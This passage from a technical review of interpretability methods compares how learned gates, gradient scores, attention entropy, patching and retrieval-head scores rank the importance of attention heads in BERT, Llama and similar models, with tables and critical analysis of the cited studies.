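rₕ starts as the head's noisy weight. After each round, the method adds log(1 − share) to rₕ, so a head with a share near 1 gets a share near 0 in later rounds. A head's gate is the sum of its shares over all K rounds, so the gates always sum to K. Lowering the temperature τ during training pushes the shares towards 0 and 1.

This method can be applied to a frozen model or trained together with the weights. The table gives BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI in percent. The gradient order and the first set of learned scores use a frozen, fine-tuned model.

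| Heads left | Gradient order, frozen | Learned scores, frozen | Learned scores, weights also trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| 96 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| 72 | 82.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| 48 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 83.2 |
| 36 | 70.8 | 76.1 | 82.5 |
| 24 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 81.5 |
| 12 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 79.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that learned scores are more useful for pruning, but in their detailed results the learned scores had a large lead over the gradient order only with 36 or fewer heads left. With 24 heads left, they were ahead by 23 points. The gradient order had a small lead at seven of the eight levels with 48 or more heads left. At the other level, 72 heads, the learned scores were ahead by 0.5 points.

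One reason may be that the learned scores are fitted separately for each value of K. The gradient order removes heads greedily, so the last 24 heads must be a subset of the last 36, and later steps cannot reverse a mistaken removal. In the four-head model, learned scores with K = 2 could keep C and one duplicate, for a score of 14, whereas the static gradient order ends with C and D, for a score of 2.

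The difference was larger in translation. With 24 of 72 heads left, the model scored 20.4 BLEU when pruned by the learned scores and 0.1 when pruned by the gradient order. With 60 heads left, the figures were 32.2 and 11.2. Such an early drop under the gradient order is surprising, because Michel and colleagues had removed about 20% of the heads from their own translation model with no noticeable loss, and 12 of 72 heads is only 17%. The models and data differ, and the way the gradient score was computed may differ too. The formula that Li and colleagues give for it leaves out the layer-wise normalisation, and a normalised gradient order might have done better.

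These results don't show how many heads the two selections shared. At least one head must have differed, because keeping the same 24 heads of the same frozen model would have given identical accuracy. Unrelated selections would share four heads on average, but the true number could be anywhere from 0 to 23, because losing one essential head can ruin a model. Li and colleagues don't report the overlap, but they do report that their jointly trained selections in BERT keep heads mostly in layers 3 to 7, and that layers 10 to 12 lose theirs first.

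With 12 heads left, accuracy was 79.7% when the weights were trained along with the gates and 56.3% when the weights were frozen. A head may therefore survive joint training because of what it learned while the other heads' gates were closing. During joint training with K = 12, the selection stopped changing after 14,000 steps, and the remaining steps only improved the weights. With K = 108, the selection never fully settled, although about 92% of the selected heads stayed the same after 17,000 steps. This suggests that the order of the less important heads is partly arbitrary.

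With the penalty used by Voita and colleagues, the number of open gates can jump, for example from 30 to 11, and the penalty then doesn't rank the heads in between. To compare the methods at equal numbers of heads, Li and colleagues had to reopen the closed gates with the highest values or close the open ones with the lowest.

### Causal head gating

Nam and colleagues fit their gates to predict the next token, so their method needs no labels or specially matched prompts. They minimise

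−log P(correct text) − λ Σₕ σ⁻¹(Gₕ)

where σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the logistic function, cut off at both ends to keep its values finite. It rises with the gate G, so a positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. They first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from this common starting point once with each sign. Without a common start, the two fits might settle on different sets of heads, and a head would look irrelevant merely because the fits had diverged. The results are two gates for each head, G⁺ and G⁻, which they turn into three scores:

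| Role | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | G⁻ |
| Interfering | low | low | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

A head with G⁺ = 0.9 and G⁻ = 0.2 scores 0.2 for facilitation, 0.1 for interference and 0.72 for irrelevance. The paper's running text instead defines irrelevance as G⁻ × (1 − G⁺). This is probably a misprint, because a head that followed the push perfectly (G⁺ = 1 and G⁻ = 0) would then score 0 for irrelevance.

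The method was applied to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, common-sense and mathematics problems. On syntax, 63% of heads had an irrelevance score of at least 0.5, and 26% had a facilitation score of at least 0.5. On mathematics, the shares were 39% and 53%.

To test the scores, Nam and colleagues set gates to 0 and to 1 in order of each score and compared the model's log-probability for the correct text. Closing facilitating heads lowered it, closing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and closing interfering heads raised it. The direction of these effects agrees with the scores. But this ablation started from the G⁺ gates, with the interfering heads already mostly closed, so it differs from ablating single heads in the complete model. The test also focuses on the heads with the highest scores, and Nam and colleagues do not give a correlation between the gate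 and ablation rankings.

They report that scores correlated at 0.95 or more between pairs of models, with an average of 0.99. The smallest model has 512 heads and the largest has 1,024, so their heads can't be matched one to one. The correlations presumably compare the distributions of scores, such as how many heads are mostly irrelevant. That would not show that the models agree on which heads matter, because two models could have the same distribution even if their important heads were in entirely different layers.

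### Gates compared with activation patching

Nam and colleagues also compared their facilitation scores with activation patching on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The first comparison used six tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital, in which the model must infer the rule from ten examples. They shuffled the answers in the examples, copied in each head's output from an intact prompt, and measured how much the model recovered. They counted a head as important if its effect was more than three standard deviations above the mean. The second comparison used abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. They looked for heads that turn words into abstract symbols, heads that predict the next symbol, and heads that retrieve the matching word, and counted those with statistically significant effects.

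In both comparisons, the heads that patching picked out scored higher on facilitation, on average, than the rest (t = 8.52 for the rule tasks and t = 11.18 for the patterns). The t statistic is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard error of that difference, and values this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, a large t can occur with a weak correlation. Suppose a model has 672 heads, and patching picks out 20 of them. All 20 have a facilitation score of 1, as do 391 of the other 652, and the rest score 0. The difference in means is 0.4 with a standard error of about 0.019, so t is about 21. But only 5% of the heads with high facilitation scores are on the patching list, and the correlation between being on the list and having a high score is 0.14. The real scores may agree with the patching list better than this, but we can't tell from the t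 values.

The facilitation score in this test was also a maximum. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates 10 times for each rule task and 20 times for each pattern, and took each head's highest score. They did so because several sets of heads may be sufficient for a task, and one fit finds only one of them. All heads were scored this way, so the maximum doesn't unfairly favour the patched heads. But it shows only whether a head ever belongs to a sufficient set, so a head that scored 1 in one fit and 0 in nine others would tie with a head that scored 1 every time. The test therefore supports only the claim that heads with large patching effects usually appear in at least one of the gate solutions. Nam and colleagues expect many heads with high facilitation scores to be missing from the patching list.

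A direct overlap comes from Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. They studied gender bias with sentences such as "The chief gave the housekeeper a tip because she", and patched in a head's attention weights from the same sentence with "he". Their gates select which heads to patch, not which to keep, so a gate of 1 means that the head gets the weights from the other sentence. They search for the group of heads with the largest joint effect ℓ on the bias measure by minimising

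1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σₕ mₕ + λ₂ Σₕ mₕ(1 − mₕ)

Here mₕ is the gate of head h. The second term penalizes every patched head, and the third is largest at mₕ = 0.5, so it pushes gates towards 0 or 1. The model's weights stay frozen.

On GPT-2 small, they compared the heads this method selected with two other selections, each containing about 20% of the model's 144 heads. One ranked heads by the effect of patching each alone. The other added heads greedily, at each step choosing the head that gave the largest effect together with those already selected.

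| Selection | Jaccard index with the learned gates | Heads shared, out of about 28 | Effect on the bias measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned gates | 1 | 28 | 0.115 |
| Greedy patching | 0.64 | about 22 | 0.116 |
| Ranking by single-head patching | 0.44 | about 17 | 0.111 |
| Unrelated list | 0.11 | about 5 | – |

The learned gates agree with both the single-head ranking and the greedy search far more than expected by chance, and more closely with the greedy search. This makes sense because the gates and the greedy search both account for the other selected heads, whereas the single-head ranking does not. Yan and colleagues also found pairs of heads whose joint effect differed clearly from the sum of their separate effects. They write that the gates and the greedy search differ in only three components, but two lists of 28 heads that differed in three would have a Jaccard index of 0.81, so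 they may be referring to something else, such as the number of heads in each layer.

The 11 or so heads that differ from the single-head ranking changed the result little, with effects of 0.115 and 0.111 for the two selections. The choice of heads mattered more in other models. In Llama-3.2-1B, with the same task and share of heads, the learned selection had an effect of 1.007 and the single-head ranking 0.358. Yan and colleagues don't report how much the two selections overlap in that model.

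Two learned selections can also differ from each other. Haider and colleagues compared their gates with DiscoGP, a method that learns which connections and individual weights to keep, on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. Their gates kept 34 heads, and the model then answered 95.8% of examples correctly. DiscoGP kept 59 heads, and the model answered 93.1% correctly. Haider and colleagues report how many heads each method kept in every layer, but not how many were the same. These counts imply that the two selections share between 4 and 24 heads, while unrelated selections would share about 14. DiscoGP kept nine heads in the last layer, where the gates kept none.

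Some of that difference comes from how the methods are designed. Haider and colleagues also gave each layer's attention its own gate, which removes all 12 heads at once when closed. They replaced a closed head's output with its output on a corrupted sentence, whereas DiscoGP used zeros. The overlap could therefore be below chance even though both methods learn their selection by gradient descent.

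### Variation between random seeds

The large differences between seeds described earlier for one Llama model also appeared in the other three that Nam and colleagues tested. The table gives the percentage of heads whose facilitation score was at least 0.5 in all ten seeds, and the percentage whose score was at least 0.5 in one or more seeds.

| Model | Syntax: every seed / at least one | Common sense | Mathematics |
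|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.2 / 72.1 | 3.9 / 56.6 | 38.3 / 81.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5 / 67.9 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 24.6 / 75.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.7 / 72.8 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.3 / 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 / 68.5 | 18.7 / 60.3 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

On syntax, about 26% of heads were facilitating in a typical fit, about 70% were facilitating in at least one seed, and about 1% were facilitating in every seed. If every seed had selected the same heads, the last two figures would also be 26%. If each seed had selected 26% of heads at random, they would be about 95% and almost zero. The observed figures are closer to the random case, although the selections clearly had something in common. A ranking from a single fit on this task would therefore be a poor basis for comparison with another method. The mathematics results are more stable, with 18% to 38% of heads facilitating in every seed.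 Random selection at the observed rate of 53% would give only 0.2%.

Other gate methods vary less between runs. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns which heads to scale up or down so that a language model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training. Across three seeds and five models, two runs shared on average about 74% of their selected heads, compared with 20% by chance, and had a mean Jaccard index of 0.58. If the gates of Yan and colleagues varied this much, their Jaccard index of 0.64 with the greedy search would be about as high as one could expect, and their 0.44 with the single-head ranking would be only moderately below that limit. The tasks and models differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide.

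Haider and colleagues ran their gates with five seeds on Llama-3.2-1B, kept about 58 of the 512 heads, and describe the selection as highly consistent. They show this with a map of the surviving heads but don't give an overlap figure. The selection may be stable because their training objective rewards the pruned model for matching the complete model's probabilities for every possible next token, whereas Nam and colleagues reward only the correct text. Several sets of heads may be able to produce the right answer, but fewer will also reproduce the rest of the model's predictions. Haider and colleagues also used test sentences from a small number of templates, which may leave fewer ways to solve the task.

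Single-head ablation has no training seed, so only the data can change its ranking. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) zeroed the output of each of 144 heads in turn and measured the change in log-probability on two separate sets of examples. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.974. Michel and colleagues reported only that their correlation was above 0.5, but they used coarser performance measures and a second dataset from a different domain. If the ablation ranking is as reproducible as the 2026 result, a low correlation between ablation and a single gate fit could be due almost entirely to variation in the gates. Averaging the gates over many seeds before comparing them with ablation would reduce that variation and give two interchangeable heads similar scores.

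## Does attention entropy pick out the same heads as scores based on the loss?

Attention entropy and gradient scores agree only weakly in the one study that reports a correlation. Choi and colleagues found correlations between −0.17 and +0.29 in BERT-base, depending on the task, and between −0.13 and −0.17 in LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 1,024 heads. A negative correlation means that focused heads tend to have higher gradient scores, which is the usual assumption, but in BERT-base the correlation was positive on five of eight tasks. The other evidence is a visual comparison in a translation model and pruning experiments that don't show how closely the rankings agree.

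### What entropy leaves out

Attention weights determine which tokens a head reads from. The head's effect on the loss also depends on the values at those tokens and on what later layers do with the output. A formula from Choi and colleagues makes the difference explicit. For the output o at a single token, the gradient score is

|Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ|, where gⱼ = vⱼ · ∂L/∂o

Here gⱼ is the change in the loss per unit of attention on token j. Entropy uses only the attention weights αⱼ. If gⱼ were the same for every token, the gradient score would be the same for any attention pattern, from perfectly focused to perfectly diffuse, because the weights sum to 1.

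When gⱼ varies, the two scores can rank heads in opposite orders. Suppose each value is a single number, and the loss falls by 1 for every unit of output:

| | Attention weights | Values | Entropy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focused head | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05, 1, 1, 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Diffuse head | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1.39 | 3 |

Entropy ranks the focused head first, but the gradient score and ablation both rank the diffuse head first, by a factor of almost 40. The focused head resembles one that puts nearly all its attention on a separator token with a small value, while the diffuse head could be averaging information over a whole sentence. If later layers didn't use the diffuse head's output, its gradient and ablation scores would both fall to 0, but its entropy would still be 1.39.

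### Confidence and relevance in translation models

Voita and colleagues compared confidence with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from a model's output to estimate how much each part of the network contributed to it. They applied it to the score of the model's top-ranked word. Relevance is therefore closer to a loss-based score than confidence is, but it is computed for the top-ranked word, which may be wrong, and without removing any heads.

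In an English-to-Russian model trained on 6 million pairs of film subtitles, they judged that the two scores agreed "to a reasonable extent", but they gave no correlation or overlap. Much of the agreement comes from positional heads, which attend to the previous or next word. These heads were mostly among the most confident and most relevant, and each one's largest attention weight averaged above 0.8 in every language pair.

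The one clear exception was the rare-word head, which was the most relevant head in the first layer but had low confidence. In sentences whose rarest word was outside the 500 most common, it gave its largest weight to that word 66% of the time, and to one of the two rarest words 83% of the time.

A head can consistently attend most to the same kind of word and still have low confidence. If it always puts a weight of 0.2 on the rarest word and 0.04 on each of 20 others, its confidence is only 0.2. Its entropy is 2.9, close to the 3.0 of an even spread, so entropy would rank it near the bottom. In all four translation models that Voita and colleagues examined, relevance ranked the rare-word head far above the rest of the first layer, so ranking by confidence alone could miss an important head.

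### Gradient scores and entropy in BERT and LLaMA

Choi and colleagues' correlations are the most direct evidence on this question. They compare scores across all the heads in a model, and the study doesn't report a rank correlation or a top-k overlap. With 144 heads, a correlation of about 0.16 is significant at the 5% level, so several of the BERT results are probably not due to chance. But even the largest, 0.29, would mean entropy accounts for only about 8% of the variation in gradient scores. Chiang and Chen's correlations between gradient scores and changes in attention patterns were similarly weak.

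Differences between layers may affect these figures. The average gradient score was 1/144 in BERT and 1/1,024 in LLaMA, so the researchers seem to have scaled the scores over the whole model instead of within each layer. If some layers have both higher entropy and higher gradient scores than others, the correlation over the whole model could be positive even if it were zero or negative within every layer.

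The study also contains a proof that the two scores are complementary, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. It shows that the responses of a single head's two scores to small changes in its attention weights are orthogonal on average if their covariance is zero. This doesn't show whether heads with low entropy have high gradient scores.

Choi and colleagues combine the two measures into a head importance-entropy score:

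combined score = α × gradient score + (1 − α) × (1 − entropy)

Each measure is first rescaled so that the lowest head in the model gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The mixing coefficient α, which is unrelated to the attention weights, is tuned for each task. A high α gives nearly the same ranking as the gradient measure, and a low α favours heads with focused attention.

They were motivated by sharp drops in accuracy when they pruned BERT by gradient score. In one sentence that the pruned model misclassified, some of the removed heads had focused on words that express sentiment, while some of the remaining heads focused on uninformative tokens. This single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

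The table gives the correlation between gradient score and entropy on each of the eight tasks. It also gives BERT's performance after pruning half its heads by either score, averaged over five random seeds. Each task has its own performance measure, with a maximum of 100.

| Task | Correlation | Pruned by gradient score | Pruned by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.02 | 60.4 | 71.2 |
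| SST-2 (sentiment) | −0.03 | 86.3 | 90.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 0.23 | 86.9 | 87.2 |
| STS-B (similarity) | −0.17 | 83.4 | 82.3 |
| QQP (paraphrase) | 0.20 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| MNLI (inference) | 0.23 | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 0.22 | 80.8 | 82.8 |
| RTE (inference) | 0.29 | 66.0 | 65.4 |

The combined score was ahead by 2.0 points on average, but nearly all of this came from CoLA and SST-2. On the other six tasks, it did better on three and worse on three. CoLA and SST-2 also have the correlations closest to zero, which fits the idea that entropy helps most when it adds independent information, though eight tasks are too few to establish this. With 20% of the heads removed, the gradient score alone did better by 0.3 points on average. In LLaMA-2-7B, with 10% to 50% of the heads removed, the combined score was ahead by 0.8 to 2.2 points on average over three tasks.

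Choi and colleagues also report that the combined score raised the pruned model's "stability" on CoLA from 41% to 83%. Stability seems to be the share of answers that match the intact model's. Their entropy-only baseline had a stability of 81%, but its performance score was exactly 50, which appears to be the score for a model that can't tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A pruned model can therefore have high stability on CoLA without keeping the heads that matter.

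### Why the combined score may prune better

On CoLA, pruning by gradient score removed heads mainly from the lower layers, while pruning by the combined score removed them from lower, middle and upper layers. The rescaled gradient scores averaged 0.03 in BERT's first layer and 0.75 in its last. On MRPC, however, the last layer averaged only 0.30, so many of its heads ranked low too.

Choi and colleagues argue that using entropy keeps specialised heads from being pruned once the redundant ones are gone. Another possibility is that pruning works better when removals are spread across layers, regardless of which heads are removed. Normalising gradient scores within each layer also tends to spread removals. The study didn't do this, so a comparison with normalised gradient scores would help to separate the two explanations.

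It is also unclear whether low or high entropy raises a head's score. In the main formula low entropy does, but an appendix gives the second term as (1 − α) × entropy, so high entropy does. The published scores suggest that this may be more than a misprint. In BERT's first layer, all the gradient scores for CoLA and QNLI are 0.06 or less, so the combined scores there depend almost entirely on entropy. Heads 2, 3, 10 and 11 have the four highest combined scores in that layer on CoLA and the four lowest on QNLI. These heads might be focused on one dataset and diffuse on the other, but it seems more likely that the sign of the entropy term was reversed for one of the datasets. If the sign did vary, the pruning results can't show that the benefit came from keeping focused heads.

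The result for the entropy-only baseline is ambiguous because it is unclear which heads were removed first. With 30% of BERT's heads removed, the baseline averaged 73.6 over the eight tasks, compared with 79.6 for random pruning and 84.5 for the gradient score. Choi and colleagues describe it as removing the most focused heads first. If that is right, focused heads matter more than average, as is usually assumed. But the baseline is called "attention deficit", meaning 1 minus entropy, and removing the heads with the lowest deficit first would remove the most diffuse heads. In that case, the same result would count against the assumption.

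### Greedy-Gnorm

Guo and Sheridan compared entropy with Greedy-Gnorm, a score based on the gradients of the weight matrices that produce a head's queries, keys and values:

score = ‖∂F/∂W_Q‖ × ‖∂F/∂W_K‖ × ‖∂F/∂W_V‖

Each factor is the size of one gradient, averaged over a set of sentences. F is the size of the model's output vector, so the score measures how sensitive the output is, though the same method could use the loss instead. Greedy-Gnorm removes the head with the lowest score, recomputes all the scores and repeats.

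They tested it on BERT and three related models. The table's counts of remaining heads are derived from the drop in each model's parameter count.

| Model and task | Heads left | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, financial sentiment | 27 of 144 | 96.8% | 90.1% |
| RoBERTa, sentiment of tweets | 139 of 384 | 87.8% | 86.4% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, language identification | 39 of 144 | 99.7% | 91.0% |
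| ALBERT, inference | 9 of 12 | 84.5% | 77.8% |

ALBERT has only 12 separate heads because all its layers share the same weights, so removing one head removes it from every layer.

Greedy-Gnorm kept more accuracy than the entropy ranking on all four models, most clearly on BERT. When Guo and Sheridan instead removed the heads with the highest Greedy-Gnorm scores first, accuracy collapsed quickly. Reversing the entropy ranking caused a slower and more erratic decline, which suggests that entropy separates important heads from unimportant ones less well. They don't report the correlation or overlap between the two rankings.

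This comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of recomputing it. That would also require testing static gradient norms and recomputed entropy. Static gradient norms might do much worse than Greedy-Gnorm, as the static gradient ranking did in the four-head model.

Recomputing entropy would probably help less than recomputing gradients. Removing a head changes the inputs only to later layers, so the entropies of other heads in the same layer and in earlier layers stay the same. If two heads in a layer are duplicates and one is removed, the other becomes essential, and its gradient can change immediately while its entropy does not. An experiment with all four combinations might therefore find that recomputing matters a lot for gradients and little for entropy.

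Greedy-Gnorm may tend to rank the most focused heads low. Changing a query or key affects the output only by changing the attention weights, and these barely move when one token already has nearly all the attention. One measure of how easily they move, 1 − Σⱼαⱼ², is 0.06 for the focused head in the earlier example and 0.75 for the diffuse one. A very focused head is therefore likely to have small query and key gradients, which Greedy-Gnorm multiplies together. The ordinary gradient score avoids this problem because its multiplier acts on the head's output, after the attention weights.

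As in the study by Choi and colleagues, the direction of Guo and Sheridan's entropy ranking is unclear. They start from the usual assumption, but they describe their reversed ranking as removing high-entropy heads first. If that description is right, their main ranking removed the focused heads first. Greedy-Gnorm still did better than both orders, but the results don't clearly show how well entropy pruning works when it follows the usual assumption.

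### Heads that predict whether an answer is correct

High-entropy heads can be the most informative ones for predicting whether a language model's answer is correct. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, made this prediction from the entropy of every head. The current version of the paper, whose Shapley values for a classifier came up earlier, is titled *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*. The study uses a variant of entropy, −log Σⱼαⱼ², which also rises as attention spreads out. A classifier takes this value for each head, averaged over a stretch of text such as the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is correct.

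In OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, the heads with the highest entropy contributed most to the classifier's predictions. This is compatible with the assumption that focused heads are important, because that assumption is about how much removing a head changes the language model's performance. The classifier can use any head whose entropy differs between right and wrong answers.

A head's usefulness to the classifier, like a high value of Bouchaffra's entropy-based Shapley score, is not evidence that the model needs the head. Suppose a head has an entropy of 2.0 before right answers and 2.5 before wrong ones, but later layers don't use its output. The head would be an excellent predictor, and removing it would do no harm. Another head might have an entropy of 0.1 on every question, which makes it useless to the classifier even if the model can't answer anything without it.

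The link between high entropy and predictive value may also be partly an artifact of the measure. Entropy can't fall below zero, so a head whose average entropy is close to zero can't vary much between questions. A head with more diffuse attention can vary more, which gives a classifier more variation to use.

Which heads are informative also seems to depend on the dataset. The study measures how well a method predicts correctness by the probability that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Across several models and datasets, a classifier averaged 0.87 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.74 when trained on a different one. A plain average of entropy over all heads, which needs no training, also averaged 0.74. So on new datasets, the classifier's learned weights for individual heads gave no measurable advantage over weighting all heads equally.

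Ostmeier and colleagues suggest that low-entropy attention patterns are more likely to reflect what the model learned well, because they are harder for training to change. They note that the size of a real training update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they did not measure. Loss-based scores use that gradient, so the study does not report a correlation between entropy and a loss-based score.

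## Do different methods name the same top heads in large language models?

Different methods often name different top heads. In Llama-3.1 8B, a language model with 1,024 heads, three methods for finding the heads that retrieve information from a long text share between zero and three of their top eight heads. The overlap is much larger among their top 32, so the methods select overlapping sets of heads but rank them differently. Scores that measure less similar things agree less. Across 17 models, similarity to human brain activity was almost uncorrelated with patching scores.

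Most studies of this question report either an overlap between top heads or a correlation, and some report neither.

### Three ways to find retrieval heads

The needle score looks for copying. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) uses needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and ask a question about it. A head copies a token if, while the model writes that token of the answer, the head gives its largest attention weight to the same token in the needle:

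needle score of h = number of needle tokens that h copies / number of needle tokens

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the active retrieval heads change from one generated token to the next, and that other heads can't replace the ones active at a given step. A head that copies one crucial token out of ten has a needle score of 0.1, so it can rank low even if the model's output depends on it.

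The query score comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They argue that the needle score misses heads that find a relevant passage without copying its words, for example when the answer is a paraphrase. Their score measures attention from the question to the document that contains the answer:

query score of h = average over question tokens of h's total attention weight on the relevant document

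The query score measures heads while the model reads the question, and the needle score measures them while it writes the answer. If one head finds the right passage and another later copies words from it, each could rank high on only one score.

Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, add a comparison with irrelevant documents. If s⁺ is a head's query score for the relevant document and s⁻ is the same quantity for an irrelevant one, then

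contrastive score of h = exp(s⁺/t) / (exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t))

where the sum covers all the irrelevant documents and t is a temperature. Suppose there is one irrelevant document. Head X gives 0.30 of its attention to the relevant document and 0.35 to the irrelevant one, while head Y gives them 0.05 and 0.01. The query score ranks X first. With t = 0.1, the contrastive score ranks Y first, by 0.60 to 0.38. With t = 0.001, Y scores almost 1 and X almost 0.

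Tran and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for Llama-3.1 8B and 0.001 for Mistral 7B. Both models have 1,024 heads. At Mistral's lower temperature, the amount of attention the relevant document gets hardly matters, as long as it is clearly more than any other document gets. We therefore expect the contrastive and query rankings to differ more in Mistral than in Llama.

### How many retrieval heads the methods share

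Tran and colleagues list the top eight heads by each score and count the overlap between longer lists. They computed the query and contrastive scores on the same 1,000 questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 similar but wrong ones, so different data can't explain why these two scores produce different lists.

| Heads shared | Llama, top 8 | Llama, top 32 | Llama, top 64 | Mistral, top 8 | Mistral, top 32 | Mistral, top 64 |
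|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and needle | 0 | 16 | 30 | 2 | 19 | 35 |
| Contrastive and query | 3 | 27 | 53 | 2 | 25 | 48 |
| Needle and query | 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – |
| Unrelated lists | 0.06 | 1 | 4 | 0.06 | 1 | 4 |

Two unrelated lists of eight heads would share at least one head about 6% of the time and at least two about 0.15%. So an overlap of two or three heads is strong evidence that the scores are related, even though most of the heads differ. The contrastive and needle lists for Llama share none of their top eight heads but 16 of their top 32, so they are clearly related too.

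Noise in the contrastive score explains little of the disagreement. When Tran and colleagues computed this score for Llama on two separate draws of 1,000 questions, the top-eight lists shared 7.3 heads on average. The heads in eighth and ninth place had nearly equal scores, so some swapping between them is expected. At least six of the eight heads also stayed the same when the questions came from medicine, science, finance or fact-checking. Tran and colleagues don't report how reproducible the needle ranking is, and noise in that ranking could account for some of its low overlap with the other rankings.

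How much the methods agree depends on how many top heads are compared. For Llama, the contrastive and query lists share 38% of their top 8 heads and 84% of their top 32. Tran and colleagues consider the longer lists less relevant because the lower-ranked heads have much lower scores and contribute little to their task. On one dataset, performance was best with the top four heads in Llama and the top nine in Mistral.

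Zhang and colleagues compared the query and needle scores on the same Llama model and found that the two rankings shared eight of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. In Tran and colleagues' data, the two rankings must share at least 11 of their top 32, because the contrastive list shares 27 heads with one and 16 with the other. The difference probably comes from the scoring data. Zhang and colleagues calculated the query score on questions about long chat histories, using only 70 examples.

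Neither study reports a correlation over all 1,024 heads.

### Whether different lists work equally well

Tran and colleagues used the selected heads to rerank search results. They gave the model a question and 40 documents, added up the selected heads' attention to each document, and sorted the documents by the total. The table shows Llama's average ranking quality across 15 datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100. A ranking scores higher when relevant documents are near the top of its first ten results.

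| Heads used for reranking | Average over 15 datasets | Quora |
|---|---|---|
| None (original search order) | 49.1 | 86.7 |
| All 1,024 | 50.2 | 78.7 |
| Top 8 by needle score | 50.0 | 80.1 |
| Top 8 by query score | 51.3 | 74.6 |
| Top 8 by contrastive score | 52.1 | 82.3 |

The needle and contrastive lists have no heads in common, but their averages differ by only 2.1 points. The query and contrastive lists differ by 0.8 points, mostly because of Quora, where the task is to find duplicate questions among many that look similar. On the other 14 datasets, the contrastive list is ahead by an average of 0.3 points. Comparing the relevant document with similar wrong ones clearly helps on a task like Quora, but seems to matter much less elsewhere.

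These results show which heads have informative attention weights, but not which heads the model needs. Reranking leaves the model unchanged, as do the classifiers that predict correctness from attention entropy. To test which heads the model needs, Zhang and colleagues removed the top 32 heads by each score from Llama and repeated the needle test. Removing the query heads made the model fail almost completely, while removing the needle heads had a much smaller effect. So the score based on copying in needle tests was worse at finding the heads that the needle test depends on. One possible reason is that copying fails if no head has first located the needle.

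The needle heads do matter. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, removing the top 50 (about 5% of the heads) lowered scores on the needle test below 50 out of 100 in every model tested, and removing random heads did much less damage. Zhang and colleagues removed fewer heads, and their model may have had enough retrieval heads left to compensate.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

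Researchers have also traced in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, to particular heads. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared two candidate explanations in 12 models with 48 to 1,200 heads.

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To measure this, Yin and Steinhardt repeat a sequence of 50 random tokens and average the attention from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. A function-vector head carries information about what the task is. Yin and Steinhardt find these heads with the same kind of activation patching that Nam and colleagues used for their rule tasks, and score each head by how much patching it raises the probability of the right answer.

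The top 2% of heads by each score had no heads in common in seven models and shared 5% to 15% in the other five. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two kinds of head are mostly distinct. But the lack of overlap is weak evidence about whether the scores are related, because the top 2% of a 1,024-head model is 20 heads, and two unrelated lists of 20 would share none about two thirds of the time.

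In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the top induction heads were similarly high on the function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is roughly 50th to 100th place, well above average but outside the top 20. Because most heads score low on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt do not base their main analysis on a correlation over all heads.

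Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, in order of induction score or function-vector score, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads, but the top 10% of heads by induction score include many function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function-vector heads and removed only other induction heads, accuracy in models with over a billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random removal. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

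The result also depends on how performance is measured. Earlier work measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. Researchers who use "in-context learning" to mean different things could therefore disagree about which heads matter for it.

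*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that three of the ten heads with the largest patching effects in the language model GPT-J also had high induction scores, between 0.31 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

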